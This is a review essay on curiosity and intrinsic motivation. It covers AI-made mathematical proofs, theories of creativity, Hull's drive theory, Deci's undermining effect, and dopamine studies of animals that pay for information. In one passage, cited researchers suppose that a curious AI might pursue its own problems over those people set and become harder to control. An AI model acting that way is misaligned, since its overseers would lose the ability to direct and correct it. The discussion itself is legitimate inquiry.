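Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign because mathematicians differ in what they want. Some solve problems as a way to understand mathematics, while others want understanding because it helps them solve problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). An essay in the Boston Review suggests that mathematicians often say they seek "understanding"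 because it sounds more respectable than play. If AI solves a problem first, its proof may still help people who wanted to understand the problem, but those who wanted to solve it themselves have lost the chance.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, responded to the declaration by saying that what counts as understanding has always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. This would change the extrinsic rewards of mathematics, and it would matter most if pleasure alone does not motivate mathematicians to explain things.

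### A harder test of invention

A computer can check a proof even if the proof was hard to find. Much of science has no such check, and researchers have to decide what to try and whether an experiment worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task of this kind, on which the research group Epoch AI tested AI models in October 2026. The models had to invent a new way of training AI that matched the gains from a recent human method they had never seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

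The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test did not vary motivation, so it can't show whether the models did poorly because they lacked the curiosity to follow up an odd result. It is at least as plausible that they did poorly because experiments are slow and noisy, or because they were older than the model that solved Navier–Stokes. People also chose this task, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model can find its own questions.

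### Does creativity require interest in the task?

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish two ideas of creativity. Functionalist creativity depends only on the product, which must be new, surprising and valuable. Ontological creativity also depends on the process and the person, who must act intentionally and be interested in the task itself. They argue that AI agents have some functionalist creativity but lack the ontological kind, partly because the agents are "not intrinsically motivated and work only on external inputs". They regard the novelty rewards that engineers add to learning programs as only an approximation of real interest.

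Nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts the ontological view as a definition. Someone who holds it can say that OpenAI's agents made a great discovery without being creative. But that would mean great discoveries do not require creativity in this sense, so the definition would no longer support the claim that they need a curious solver.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also cite evidence that interest makes people's work more creative. In one study, published in 1985, the psychologist Teresa Amabile asked 72 creative writers to write two short poems. Before the second, one group considered external reasons for writing, such as money or recognition, another considered reasons such as enjoyment, and a third considered no reasons. The first group wrote less creative poems than either of the others. This is good evidence that thinking about rewards can harm people's creative work. It doesn't show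 that a language model needs interest to do such work, because a model may have no interest for rewards to displace.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also doubt that current agents can change the framework of a field the way the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry did. They think these agents can prove theorems from established premises but cannot come up with original ones. The 2026 proofs do not settle this, because they answer questions that mathematicians had already stated precisely. The proofs may contain ideas that later change how mathematicians think, but finding out will take time, especially for one proof that is 17 million lines long.

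Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who wrote that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. They also cite research suggesting that people are more creative when they find a problem themselves than when they are given one. An AI system that chose problems because they interested it might therefore make discoveries that nobody would think to request. But Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that it might also prefer useless problems to the ones people gave it, and become harder to control.

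## Monkeys and students who solved puzzles without pay

Amabile's writers produced less creative poems after thinking about money and recognition. That experiment belongs to a line of research that began with rats and monkeys, as an argument against Clark Hull's theory of reward. Hull, among the most influential American psychologists of the 1940s, held that all reward ultimately comes from relieving a bodily need. In Barto's account of the theory, a shortage of food or water creates a drive, which makes the animal active. The animal then becomes more likely to repeat any action that reduces the drive. Sex and the avoidance of pain work similarly. A neutral event that regularly comes before relief, such as the click of a food dispenser, becomes rewarding by association.

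If Hull was right, no animal should learn a task or keep working at it unless the task has relieved a need or become associated with relief. Animals eagerly eat things that meet no apparent need, which is some evidence against this view. Stronger evidence came from animals that learned and worked without a food reward.

### Rats in a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. Some rats found food in the goal box every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. Others found the box empty for ten days and kept entering dead ends. On day 11 the experimenters put food in the box for them too. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook chart of the results, shows that by day 12 they did as well as the rats that had been fed there all along. One meal could hardly have taught them the whole maze, so they had probably learned much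 of the layout already but had no reason to use it until there was food.

The unfed rats may have had a reward other than food. The experimenters lifted each rat out of the maze at the end of a run, and defenders of Hull argued that this was mildly rewarding. The unfed rats did improve a little before day 11.

The result is weaker evidence for curiosity than it may seem, because a rat could register where each turning leads without wanting to know, as Tolman believed. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models such learning with a table that a simulated animal can build up just by moving around. For each place s, the table holds the number of visits the animal expects to make to every other place s′, with later visits counted for less. The value of a place is then

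V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the entry in the table, R(s′) is the reward at s′, and the sum runs over all places. Suppose that a rat at some junction usually reaches the goal box three steps later and then leaves the maze. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entry for the goal box is 0.9³, or about 0.73. While the box is empty, the junction has a value of 0.73 × 0 = 0. After one meal worth 1, its value is 0.73. The simpler learner described earlier would need several runs for the value to spread back that far.

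The entries depend on where the animal usually goes, so how it spends its unrewarded days should affect how fast it learns later. An older experiment by Karn and Munn supports this. Before any food appeared, some rats explored the maze until they reached the empty spot where food would later be, while others only got used to confinement. The kind of experience significantly affected how well the rats learned once there was food to find.

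The change on day 12 is better evidence of agency than the ten days of wandering, because once the rats had something to aim for, they used what they already knew to get it.

### Harlow's monkeys

Harry Harlow, Margaret Kuenne Harlow and Donald Meyer reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at a complicated mechanical puzzle and learn to open it without mistakes, with no reward from the experimenters. Zviran's *Monkeys Driven by Non-Biological Intrinsic Drive*, a consultancy's summary of the study, says that the eight monkeys began playing with the puzzle immediately. On days 13 and 14 they solved it in under 60 seconds about two-thirds of the time. After the experimenters started giving raisins for solutions, the monkeys made more errors and solved the puzzle less often.

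The monkeys kept working on the puzzle without food, when an interest learned through food should have faded. This counts against the reply a follower of Hull could make, that handling things has become rewarding by association because monkeys get much of their food that way. The effect of the raisins is harder to interpret, because food may have spoiled the monkeys' interest in the puzzle or just made them clumsy in their hurry to get it. To find out which, the experimenters would have had to stop the raisins and see whether the monkeys still wanted to play.

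Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, showed that monkeys will also work for a view. He put each monkey in a dim, closed box with a yellow door and a blue door, and left only the blue one unlocked. The monkeys learned to push the blue door, although this only let them look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. Most of them kept this up for many hours.

### When naming a drive explains something

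Harlow and his colleagues proposed that monkeys have a "strong and persistent manipulation drive". Other psychologists added drives for curiosity, exploration and activity. They proposed the activity drive because animals would learn a task for the chance to run in a wheel. These proposals kept Hull's principle that reward is the reduction of a drive, but dropped the idea that every drive comes from a bodily need.

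The psychologist Judson Brown, who was sympathetic to Hull, complained that explanations based on such drives were often circular. His example, in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), was an animal facing a strange object. If the animal approaches, the experimenter credits a curiosity drive, and if it stays away, the experimenter says it was afraid. Either result fits, so the drive can't be used to predict what the animal will do. Experimenters also tended to judge how novel an object was by whether animals explored it. A rat that sniffs a small block of wood may be responding to its novelty or to its close resemblance to a pellet of laboratory food.

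Hunger avoids this circularity because an experimenter can produce it by withholding food, and it predicts other behaviour, such as running faster and learning new ways to get food. Some later experiments on curiosity meet the same standard. Brown reports that Butler's monkeys opened the door more often the longer they had gone without anything to look at. Rats also learned which arm of a Y-shaped maze led to a large box full of wooden blocks, which they could explore but not eat. So the chance to explore can reward behaviour that is not itself exploration.

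In 1957, Dember, Earl and Paradise made a more specific prediction. They proposed that animals like things slightly more complex than they are used to, and that things seem simpler as they become familiar. If so, preferences should shift towards complexity and rarely back. They put rats in a figure-eight track with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. The vertical stripes were more complex to a running rat because they flickered past, while the horizontal ones looked nearly constant. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, but few switched the other way. In another experiment, rats chose between horizontal stripes and plain walls, and their preference shifted towards the stripes. The experimenters had decided which walls were more complex before seeing which the rats preferred, so Brown's objection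 does not apply.

A correct prediction doesn't show which mechanism produced the behaviour. Rats in a T-shaped maze tend to alternate between the left and right arms, even when neither contains food. But if the experimenter changes the surroundings between runs, they will repeat the same turn, so they seem to tire of the place rather than the movement. An animal that tires of familiar places will explore even if novelty doesn't attract it.

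### White's motive for competence

Robert White argued in 1959 that adding drives to Hull's list stretched the idea of a drive too far. Curiosity does not correct a shortage in the body, and it fades gradually instead of ending with something like a meal. A rat that seeks out novelty also seems to increase its curiosity, whereas Hull's theory says a fall in a drive is rewarding. White proposed a single motive, "effectance", to cover exploring, handling things and being active. It is a need to affect one's surroundings, and satisfying it makes an animal more competent at dealing with them.

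Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find a similar idea in the work of Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause". Woodworth thought that drives such as hunger often interrupt this kind of activity rather than produce it. White similarly thought that effectance fills "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". White's description fits a well-fed kitten playing with string better than it fits hungry rats that explore a new place before eating, or rats that cross an electrified grid to reach one.

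White's motive would be as circular as the drives he criticised if it covered everything animals do without being fed for it. But a test could separate it from curiosity. One monkey would have a latch it can move, and another would watch a latch that moves by itself whenever the first monkey moves its own. The monkey with control should stay interested longer if White was right, but both should stay interested for about as long if only novelty matters.

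White rejected Hull's account of what makes something rewarding, but he did not claim that exploration is unrewarded. He thought having an effect on the world is satisfying in itself.

### Deci's paid and unpaid students

The experiments on animals had suggested that people, too, might do things without an extrinsic reward. Psychologists still needed a way to measure how much someone wanted to, and Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, devised one. In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), he counts people as intrinsically motivated if they get "no apparent rewards except the activity itself". The word "apparent" allows for a reward inside the person.

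*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes Deci's first experiment. Deci asked 24 students to build pictured shapes from three-dimensional Soma puzzle pieces, in three sessions on different days. In the middle of each session, he left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked. An observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles, and Deci used this free-choice time as his measure of intrinsic motivation.

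In the first session, nobody received money. In the second, Deci paid half the students $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them that the budget had run out, and again nobody earned anything. During the break in the third session, the students who had been paid spent less time on the puzzles than they had during the break in the first, and the unpaid students showed no comparable drop. Deci had predicted this result, whereas a behaviourist would have expected students to do more puzzles when paid and return to their original level when the payments stopped. Psychologists call this the undermining effect.

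Deci also ran an experiment at a student newspaper, where he paid one team of four headline writers 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, these writers barely got any faster, while an unpaid team of four kept improving. In a third experiment, he gave students praise instead of money, and they stayed interested in the puzzles while the control group's interest declined.

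None of these results is strong. The difference in the first experiment was marginally significant, and the newspaper study compared just two teams. Writing headlines quickly is also a doubtful sign of enjoying the work. Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, raised several problems with Deci's methods. Ryan and colleagues, who support Deci's theory, say a leading journal would very likely reject Deci's paper today. They add that students may not have felt free during a break in the middle of an experiment.

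Later experiments dealt with some of these problems. In 1972 Deci assigned students at random to different kinds of reward and measured their free-choice time once, at the end. Pay for solving puzzles reduced it, but pay for just turning up did not. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett offered some nursery-school children a "good player award" for drawing. Days later, these children spent less of their free time drawing than children who had received no award. Interest did not drop significantly among children who got the award as a surprise after drawing. So interest seems to fall when people do something in order to get a reward, not simply because they receive one.

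Deci and Ryan developed these findings into self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel competent, to feel that their actions are their own (autonomy), and to feel connected to others. On this theory, a reward can show people that they are doing well, which increases their interest, or make them feel controlled, which reduces it. In *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context* (1983), Ryan, Mims and Koestner tested this on 96 students working on puzzles and concluded that a reward's effect depends on whether the feedback or the control stands out more. Even praise increased interest only when the experimenter gave it in a way that did not feel controlling.

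### How large is the effect?

By the 1990s there were about a hundred experiments, and psychologists disagreed about how to interpret them. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined them in a 1994 meta-analysis and found that the undermining effect was minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan published their own meta-analysis of 128 studies in 1999. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they call the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. They said that Cameron and her colleagues had used wrong numbers and put some experiments in the wrong categories.

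The 1999 analysis reported each effect as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups measured in standard deviations. For free-choice time, d was −0.40 when people got the reward for working on the task at all, −0.36 when they had to finish it, and −0.28 when they had to do it well. If free-choice time follows a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person spends less time on the task than about 66% of unrewarded people. Praise and other positive feedback increased free-choice time (d = 0.33). Physical rewards such as money and prizes tended to reduce motivation more in children than in college students.

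People's reported interest fell much less than their free-choice time, by 0.15 when they were rewarded for working on a task and 0.17 when they were rewarded for finishing it. Either people did not notice how much interest they had lost, or free-choice time measures something besides interest.

Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with a new meta-analysis. They still concluded that rewards do no harm in general, and found that rewards increased free-choice time on dull tasks. But they also found harm on interesting tasks when people expected a physical reward that was only loosely tied to how well they did. By then the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggested, and much of their remaining disagreement was over whether the harm is common enough to worry teachers and employers.

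In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) analysed 183 sets of data on performance in schools, workplaces and sport. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not there were incentives. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of performance better than incentives did, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity. When incentives depended directly on performance, intrinsic motivation was a weaker predictor.

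These results show that the two kinds of motivation can work together, but they do not contradict Deci. His experiments measured what people did after the money stopped, and he had never denied that money makes people work while they are getting it. Many of the studies that Cerasoli and colleagues combined were correlational, so good performance may have made some people more interested.

### The brain's response after pay stops

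Kou Murayama and colleagues looked for the undermining effect in the brain in 2010. Their 28 participants lay in a scanner and tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds, which people find surprisingly enjoyable. The researchers told half of them they would earn money for each success. The other half played without expecting money and got a similar sum afterwards. Everyone later played a second session, knowing they would not be paid for successes. After each session, they had a break outside the scanner in which they could keep playing.

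In the first session, success produced more activity than failure in the striatum and midbrain, two areas involved in the brain's response to reward. This difference appeared in both groups but was larger in the group working for money. In the second session, these areas responded less in people who had previously worked for money than in the others. People with weaker responses also tended to play less during their breaks.

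Hitting the target seems to have been rewarding even without pay, which supports the idea that a reward mechanism lies behind this kind of interest. But a scanner measures blood flow rather than pleasure, and players got feedback on whether they had succeeded. Their brains may have been responding to that and not to the fun of playing.

The main finding has also proved hard to repeat. Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014), in *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, ran a similar study with 64 people. Money increased activity in the striatum and midbrain while people were earning it, but afterwards the activity did not fall below that of an unpaid group. Praise led to a stronger brain response to success after the praise had stopped. The link between brain activity and interest may not be simple either. Marsden, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Diminished neural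 responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, found that weaker responses went with more intrinsic motivation.

### Does pay compete with another reward?

The undermining effect might seem to show that interest is not a kind of reward. If a puzzle gives a student 2 units of reward and money adds 3, she should get 5 while Deci pays her and 2 once he stops. If she instead acts as though the puzzle were worth only 1 after the payments end, simply adding the rewards cannot explain her behaviour.

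But this only counts against the assumption that the puzzle's own reward stays fixed. In Barto's version of reinforcement learning, a reward can depend on the animal's internal state as well as the outside world, which is why food is worth more to a hungry rat. Pay could change a person's state and make the same puzzle less rewarding. *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* (2026) cites an argument that interest and incentives use the same dopamine circuits, and says the two can coexist or shift over time. On that view, undermining is an interaction between two rewards.

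Disappointment is the simplest candidate explanation. After the paid session, the student expects 5 and gets 2, a reward prediction error of −3, although she likes the puzzle as much as ever. This would explain a drop straight after the money stops, but the drop should disappear as she learns to expect 2 again. Similarly, Goswami and Urminsky found in 2017 that people did less of a task immediately after an incentive ended, then returned to their earlier level or went above it. The researchers attributed the drop to people wanting a break after working hard for the money, not to lost interest. If so, anyone who observes only a single eight-minute period could easily mistake a short rest for a lasting change.

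Disappointment and tiredness don't easily explain why the children with a surprise award kept drawing, since they too had received something for drawing that they would not get the next time. Another possibility is that pay changes what people conclude about their own motives. Suppose that a student isn't sure whether she likes Soma puzzles and thinks the chances are even. If she likes them, there is an 80% chance that she will carry on unpaid, and if she doesn't, a 20% chance. When she finds herself carrying on, she can conclude that she probably likes them (0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%). If someone pays her to solve them, the two chances rise to 90% and 80%. Carrying on is then almost no evidence that she likes them, and her estimate rises only to about 53%. A surprise award, or pay just for turning up, cannot have been her reason for carrying on, so it leaves the 80% estimate unchanged.

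Pay may also change how people see the relationship. Albrecht and colleagues describe how payment for performance can make an activity feel like a business contract, in which it would be odd to keep working for nothing. A stronger claim, from self-determination theory, is that payment takes away the satisfaction of acting on one's own initiative. In all these accounts, money affects interest through what it means to the person, which can explain why the same sum reduces interest in one setting and not in another.

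It is less clear that very young children think this way. In 2008 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello studied toddlers with an average age of 20 months, who nearly always picked up things an adult had dropped. Each time they helped, toddlers in one group received a cube that worked a musical toy, those in a second group were thanked, and those in a third got no response. When the toddlers later had more chances to help, the ones who had received cubes helped less than the others. A 20-month-old is unlikely to be weighing up evidence about its own motives. It may have learned to help in order to get a cube, and so helped less once there were no more cubes.

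Self-determination theory explains the undermining effect as a loss of interest that occurs when people stop feeling like the source of their own actions. That feeling is close to agency but not the same as it. A student who drops the puzzle when the pay stops may have come to treat it as a way to earn money. If so, picking up a magazine instead is how an agent with that goal should adapt.

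## Animals and people who pay for information they cannot use

People waiting for an exam result usually want it as soon as possible, although hearing sooner will not change the mark. Such information is called non-instrumental because nobody can use it to change the outcome. Experimenters can use it to study curiosity by keeping the food, water or money the same and varying only how early the news arrives. In animals, they can also record from single neurons, which is far more precise than scanning people's brains during a stopwatch game.

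### Early news of a drink

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two rhesus monkeys choose between two coloured targets on a screen by looking at one. A few seconds later, the monkey got either a big drink of about 1 millilitre of water or a tiny one of 0.04 millilitres. Both drinks were equally likely, whichever target it chose. Before the drink came, a symbol appeared that showed which drink it would be if the monkey had chosen one colour, but was random if it had chosen the other.

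Within a few days, both monkeys preferred the informative colour. Monkey Z chose it about 80% of the time and monkey V almost always, although it brought them no extra water.

The early symbol might still have helped the monkeys prepare for the water. A monkey that knows a big drink is coming could tense its cheeks, for example, and enjoy the water more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second task, in which another symbol always showed whether a big drink was coming 1.5 seconds before the water arrived. The monkey now had time to prepare whatever it chose, and its choice only determined whether it found out immediately or about two seconds later. Both monkeys still clearly preferred to find out immediately. This makes physical preparation an unlikely explanation, but a monkey might still choose the early symbol because it enjoys looking forward to a big drink.

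When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the two colours, both monkeys switched to the newly informative one, which suggests they were following the information rather than a favourite colour. This is modest evidence of agency, because they changed their behaviour when the means to the same end changed. But they could have relearned the colours by trial and error, whereas Tolman's rats changed their behaviour after a single meal.

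### How the dopamine neurons responded

During the first task, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 midbrain neurons that they presumed, from their location and firing pattern, to release dopamine. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes a later method that makes dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so researchers can identify them with more confidence.

The neurons tracked reward prediction errors for water. Monkey V's big drink was 0.88 millilitres and its tiny drink was 0.04, so before it knew which was coming, it could expect an average of 0.46. A symbol for the big drink gives an error of 0.88 − 0.46 = +0.42, and one for the tiny drink gives 0.04 − 0.46 = −0.42. The neurons fired more at the first symbol and less at the second. After a random symbol, which gives no error, they responded little until the water arrived.

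The neurons also responded to the coloured targets, which was a new finding. Both colours were followed by 0.46 millilitres of water on average, so a learner that values only water should have no prediction error when either appears. But the typical neuron fired more when only the informative colour was on offer and less when only the random colour was. We would expect this if information has a value of its own. Suppose it is worth an extra x. One-third of the trials offered only the informative colour, one-third only the random colour, and one-third both. A monkey that always chooses information gets it on two-thirds of trials, so it expects an extra 2x/3 on average. When only one colour is on offer, the informative colour therefore gives an error of +x/3, and the random colour gives −2x/3.

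The effect was modest. In a randomly picked pair of trials, one of each kind, the average neuron fired more for the informative colour about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka had selected the 47 neurons because they responded to water, so the result shows that such neurons can also respond to information, but not how common neurons that respond to both are. The evidence is stronger because the neural response followed the monkeys' preferences. It was stronger in monkey V than in monkey Z, and stronger in monkey Z on days when it chose information more often.

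A dopamine response to the informative colour does not show that information is rewarding in itself. Dopamine neurons also respond to things that only predict a reward, even indirectly. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes experiments in which an animal first learns that stimulus A comes before stimulus B, and later that B comes before a reward. Its dopamine neurons then respond to A, although A has never been paired with a reward. The informative colour might similarly get its value from something that follows it, such as the pleasure of good news.

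### What the news is worth

The amount of reward an animal gives up for information measures how much it values that information. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, gave similar tasks to 565 people and four monkeys. The people chose between two offers at a time, each with four possible payouts shown as stacks of one-cent coins. Some offers came with early news of the payout. People chose these 69% of the time and would give up an average of 1 cent for the news, or 17% of the average expected payout. One monkey would give up 0.048 millilitres of juice, or 16%.

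People would pay more for news of an uncertain payout (1.06 cents) than of a certain one (0.72 cents). They paid for news of the certain payout even though they already knew what they would get. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted another picture to look at, or confirmation that the money would reach their accounts. Uncertainty about the amount therefore does not explain a large part of what people paid.

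Mice also give up water for information they cannot use. In *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, Bussell, Badman and colleagues trained thirsty mice to choose between two ports that gave water equally often after a ten-second wait. At one port, a smell revealed whether water was coming. The mice chose that port on 68% of trials in the first version of the study, released in 2023, and on 78% in the version published in July 2026, according to Thau (2026), in *Wouldn't you like to know?* They still preferred it when it gave less water, as long as the difference was no more than 4 to 6 microlitres. In the first version, Bussell and colleagues estimated that this was more than half the water a mouse could expect.

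The information may have been of some use to the mice. After a smell that meant no water, they nearly always left the port, which spared them a pointless wait. Bussell and colleagues checked whether the mice that left more often also preferred information more, and found no strong correlation. This makes it less likely that the mice preferred information because it saved them waiting, but does not rule it out.

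Starlings have given up even more for information. They preferred an option that gave food on 5% of trials to one that gave it on 50%, when only the first signalled the outcome in advance. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, cite this result and suggest that such choices may make sense in the wild, where a bird that knows a chase will fail can give it up and look for other prey.

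People will also risk pain out of curiosity. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, describe a 2020 experiment in which people gambled to satisfy their curiosity or their hunger, at the risk of an electric shock. They were more likely to accept the gamble when the caudate, a part of the striatum, was more active. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes another experiment, in which people asked to entertain themselves with their thoughts could also give themselves several kinds of shock. Most of those who shocked themselves tried every kind, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, where they could try each strength beforehand, as we would expect if they mainly wanted to know what the shocks felt like.

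### Why would anyone want early news?

The simplest account is that information is a reward in itself, as water is to a thirsty animal. The review *To know or not to know?* cites the dopamine recordings in support of this view. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest why a brain might work this way. An animal that learns from predictions learns faster when reliable cues come early, so it should seek places that have them. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms depend on such cues but do not seek them out.

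Alternatively, animals may want good news rather than information. Half of the early news in the monkey experiment was good and half was bad. If good news attracts an animal more than bad news repels it, the informative option will be more attractive overall. Suppose a symbol's appeal equals the square of the millilitres of water it predicts. For monkey V, the symbol for the big drink is then worth 0.88², or 0.77, and the symbol for the tiny drink is worth almost nothing, so the average is 0.39. A random symbol predicts 0.46 millilitres and is worth 0.46², or 0.21, so the monkey would choose the informative colour even if it did not care about information.

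Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found in 2024 that humans and monkeys both put a higher value on news about uncertain payouts, although most of the humans avoided risk and most of the monkeys sought it. The pattern held among risk-averse people as well as risk-seeking ones. One might have expected only risk-seekers to want early news, because the same squaring would make a monkey prefer a gamble to a certain drink of average size.

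Ajuwon and colleagues tested the good-news account in goldfish, which can learn to associate a signal with food. If this ordinary kind of learning is enough to make animals seek early news, goldfish should seek it too. Eight fish chose between two sides of a tank, each of which gave food half the time after five seconds. On one side, a coloured circle revealed the outcome in advance. After more than 500 choices each, the fish showed no preference for that side. They waited near the feeder when food was certain and swam away when there would be none, so they understood the signals.

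Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that simple associative learning is not enough to produce a preference for information, at least in goldfish. But the good-news account requires good news to attract more than bad news repels, and the opposite seems to have been true of these fish. Given a direct choice between signals, they chose the signal for certain food over the signal for a 50% chance of food only 46% of the time, and the signal for no food over the 50% signal just 17% of the time. The good-news account therefore also predicts that these fish would not seek information. The five-second wait may also have been too short to produce a preference.

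The wait matters because early news might be attractive for what it does to the time before the reward. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, start from the idea that looking forward to something is pleasant, and propose that unexpected good news makes it more pleasant still. In their model, the value Q of a signal is

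Q = η V[anticipation] + V[reward]

where V[reward] is the discounted value of the reward and V[anticipation] is the discounted pleasure of looking forward to it, added up over the wait. The weight η is η₀ + c|δ|, where η₀ is the ordinary strength of anticipation, δ is the prediction error that the signal causes, and c sets how much a surprise strengthens anticipation.

The model can explain why pigeons sometimes prefer a 50% chance of food with early news to certain food, but only if the wait is long enough. Suppose food is worth 1 and anticipating it over a long wait adds another 1, so the certain option is worth 2. If a surprise makes anticipation four times as strong, good news on the risky option is worth 1 + 4 = 5. It comes half the time, so the risky option is worth 2.5 and the pigeon prefers it. If the wait is so short that ordinary anticipation adds only 0.1, the certain option is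 worth 1.1 and the risky one is worth half of 1.4, or 0.7. In the original experiment, some pigeons pecked excitedly after good news on the risky option but stayed fairly quiet while waiting for certain food.

Iigaya and colleagues then tested the effect of waiting on 14 heterosexual men, using pictures of attractive women as the reward. The men had no clear preference for early news when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but preferred it when the wait was 20 or 40 seconds. A second experiment with 31 men gave the same result. The men also seemed to dread getting no picture, and bad news seemed to strengthen this dread. At short waits, dread and pleasant anticipation roughly cancelled out.

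Mice and monkeys also value early news more when the wait is longer. Bussell and colleagues estimated that mice become indifferent to it when the wait is only one to four seconds. This effect of waiting counts against a fixed reward for each piece of information, but it doesn't specifically support pleasant anticipation, because if uncertainty is unpleasant, a longer wait also means more unpleasantness to avoid. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, treats both explanations as open, along with simple pleasure in finding things out.

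Bromberg-Martin and colleagues also examined which kind of uncertainty matters by comparing two kinds of offer. The first had an even chance of a big or small reward. The second had a 25% chance of each and a 50% chance of something in between. The second is more uncertain as measured by entropy (1.5 bits compared with 1 bit), but its rewards are less spread out, with a standard deviation about 71% as large. People and monkeys valued news more for the first kind, so they seem to care about how much they stand to gain or lose and not just about how many possibilities there are. This rules out a simple reward for each bit of information, but it does not separate relief from anticipation, because widely spread rewards also cause larger prediction errors, which strengthen anticipation in Iigaya's model.

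Unpleasant outcomes would make a better test, because early news of a shock should increase an animal's dread in Iigaya's model but would still end its uncertainty. In a 1979 review, Pietro Badia and colleagues described experiments in which rats preferred shocks that came with a warning. This preference fits relief from uncertainty better than Iigaya's model, though the rats may also prefer warnings because they can relax whenever the signal is absent.

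Lau and colleagues studied curiosity about outcomes that were already settled. In a scanner, 38 people pumped up imaginary balloons, winning more points for a bigger balloon but none if it burst. After a win, they could find out how much bigger the balloon could have grown, though they sometimes had to wait up to six seconds to see. They chose to look 52% of the time, although they nearly always learned that they had missed out on points. On a scale from −10 to 10, they rated the change in their mood at −0.42 on average after looking and 0.47 after not looking. The caudate and the dopamine-producing part of the midbrain were more active when they chose to look.

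Anticipation cannot explain these choices, because the players had already won their points and could expect no further reward on that trial. A liking for good news cannot explain them either. Uncertainty does not explain them well, since people who had stopped at a small balloon were more uncertain about its limit but no more likely to look. Lau and colleagues suggest that players wanted to check whether they had chosen sensibly. The players also pumped more after learning that they had missed out on a lot. Each limit was random, but seeing many might teach someone the usual range, so the players may have had some reason to think the information useful.

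Several mechanisms therefore probably make people and animals seek information they cannot use. Anticipation could matter when a bird is waiting for food, and the wish to check a decision could matter when a person has just made one.

### One value for water and news?

An animal that gives up water for information seems to need some way to compare the two. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found a possible mechanism in the lateral habenula, a small and evolutionarily old structure that helps control dopamine neurons. Neurons there fire less for better offers. Many of the 375 they recorded reflected the total value of an offer, combining the expected juice, the delay and the promise of information. In the pallidum, which sends signals to the habenula, many neurons responded to only some of these features.

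The researchers then stimulated the habenula with a weak current while monkeys looked at the second of two offers. The monkeys became less likely to choose that offer, as if it contained 0.164 millilitres less juice for one monkey and 0.036 less for the other. Stimulation during the first offer had no clear effect. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that habenula activity can change a decision, but it does not show why the news had value. Iigaya and colleagues can explain earlier recordings from the habenula as ordinary reward prediction errors if they count the pleasure of anticipation as part of the reward. In a follow-up study of people, *The value of what's to come*, the midbrain's response to early news matched this model's prediction errors.

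Other parts of the brain keep information and reward more separate. Bussell and colleagues recorded 1,138 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice, an area behind the forehead that is important for decisions. Smells that promised information and smells that promised water activated different but overlapping groups of neurons. In people, Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander identified two regions of the prefrontal cortex that encode reward and information independently (*Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information*). Separate signals could still feed into a combined one, as the habenula results suggest. Separate coding is some evidence against the idea that information is just another sign of coming water, but pleasure at good news could also have its own neurons.

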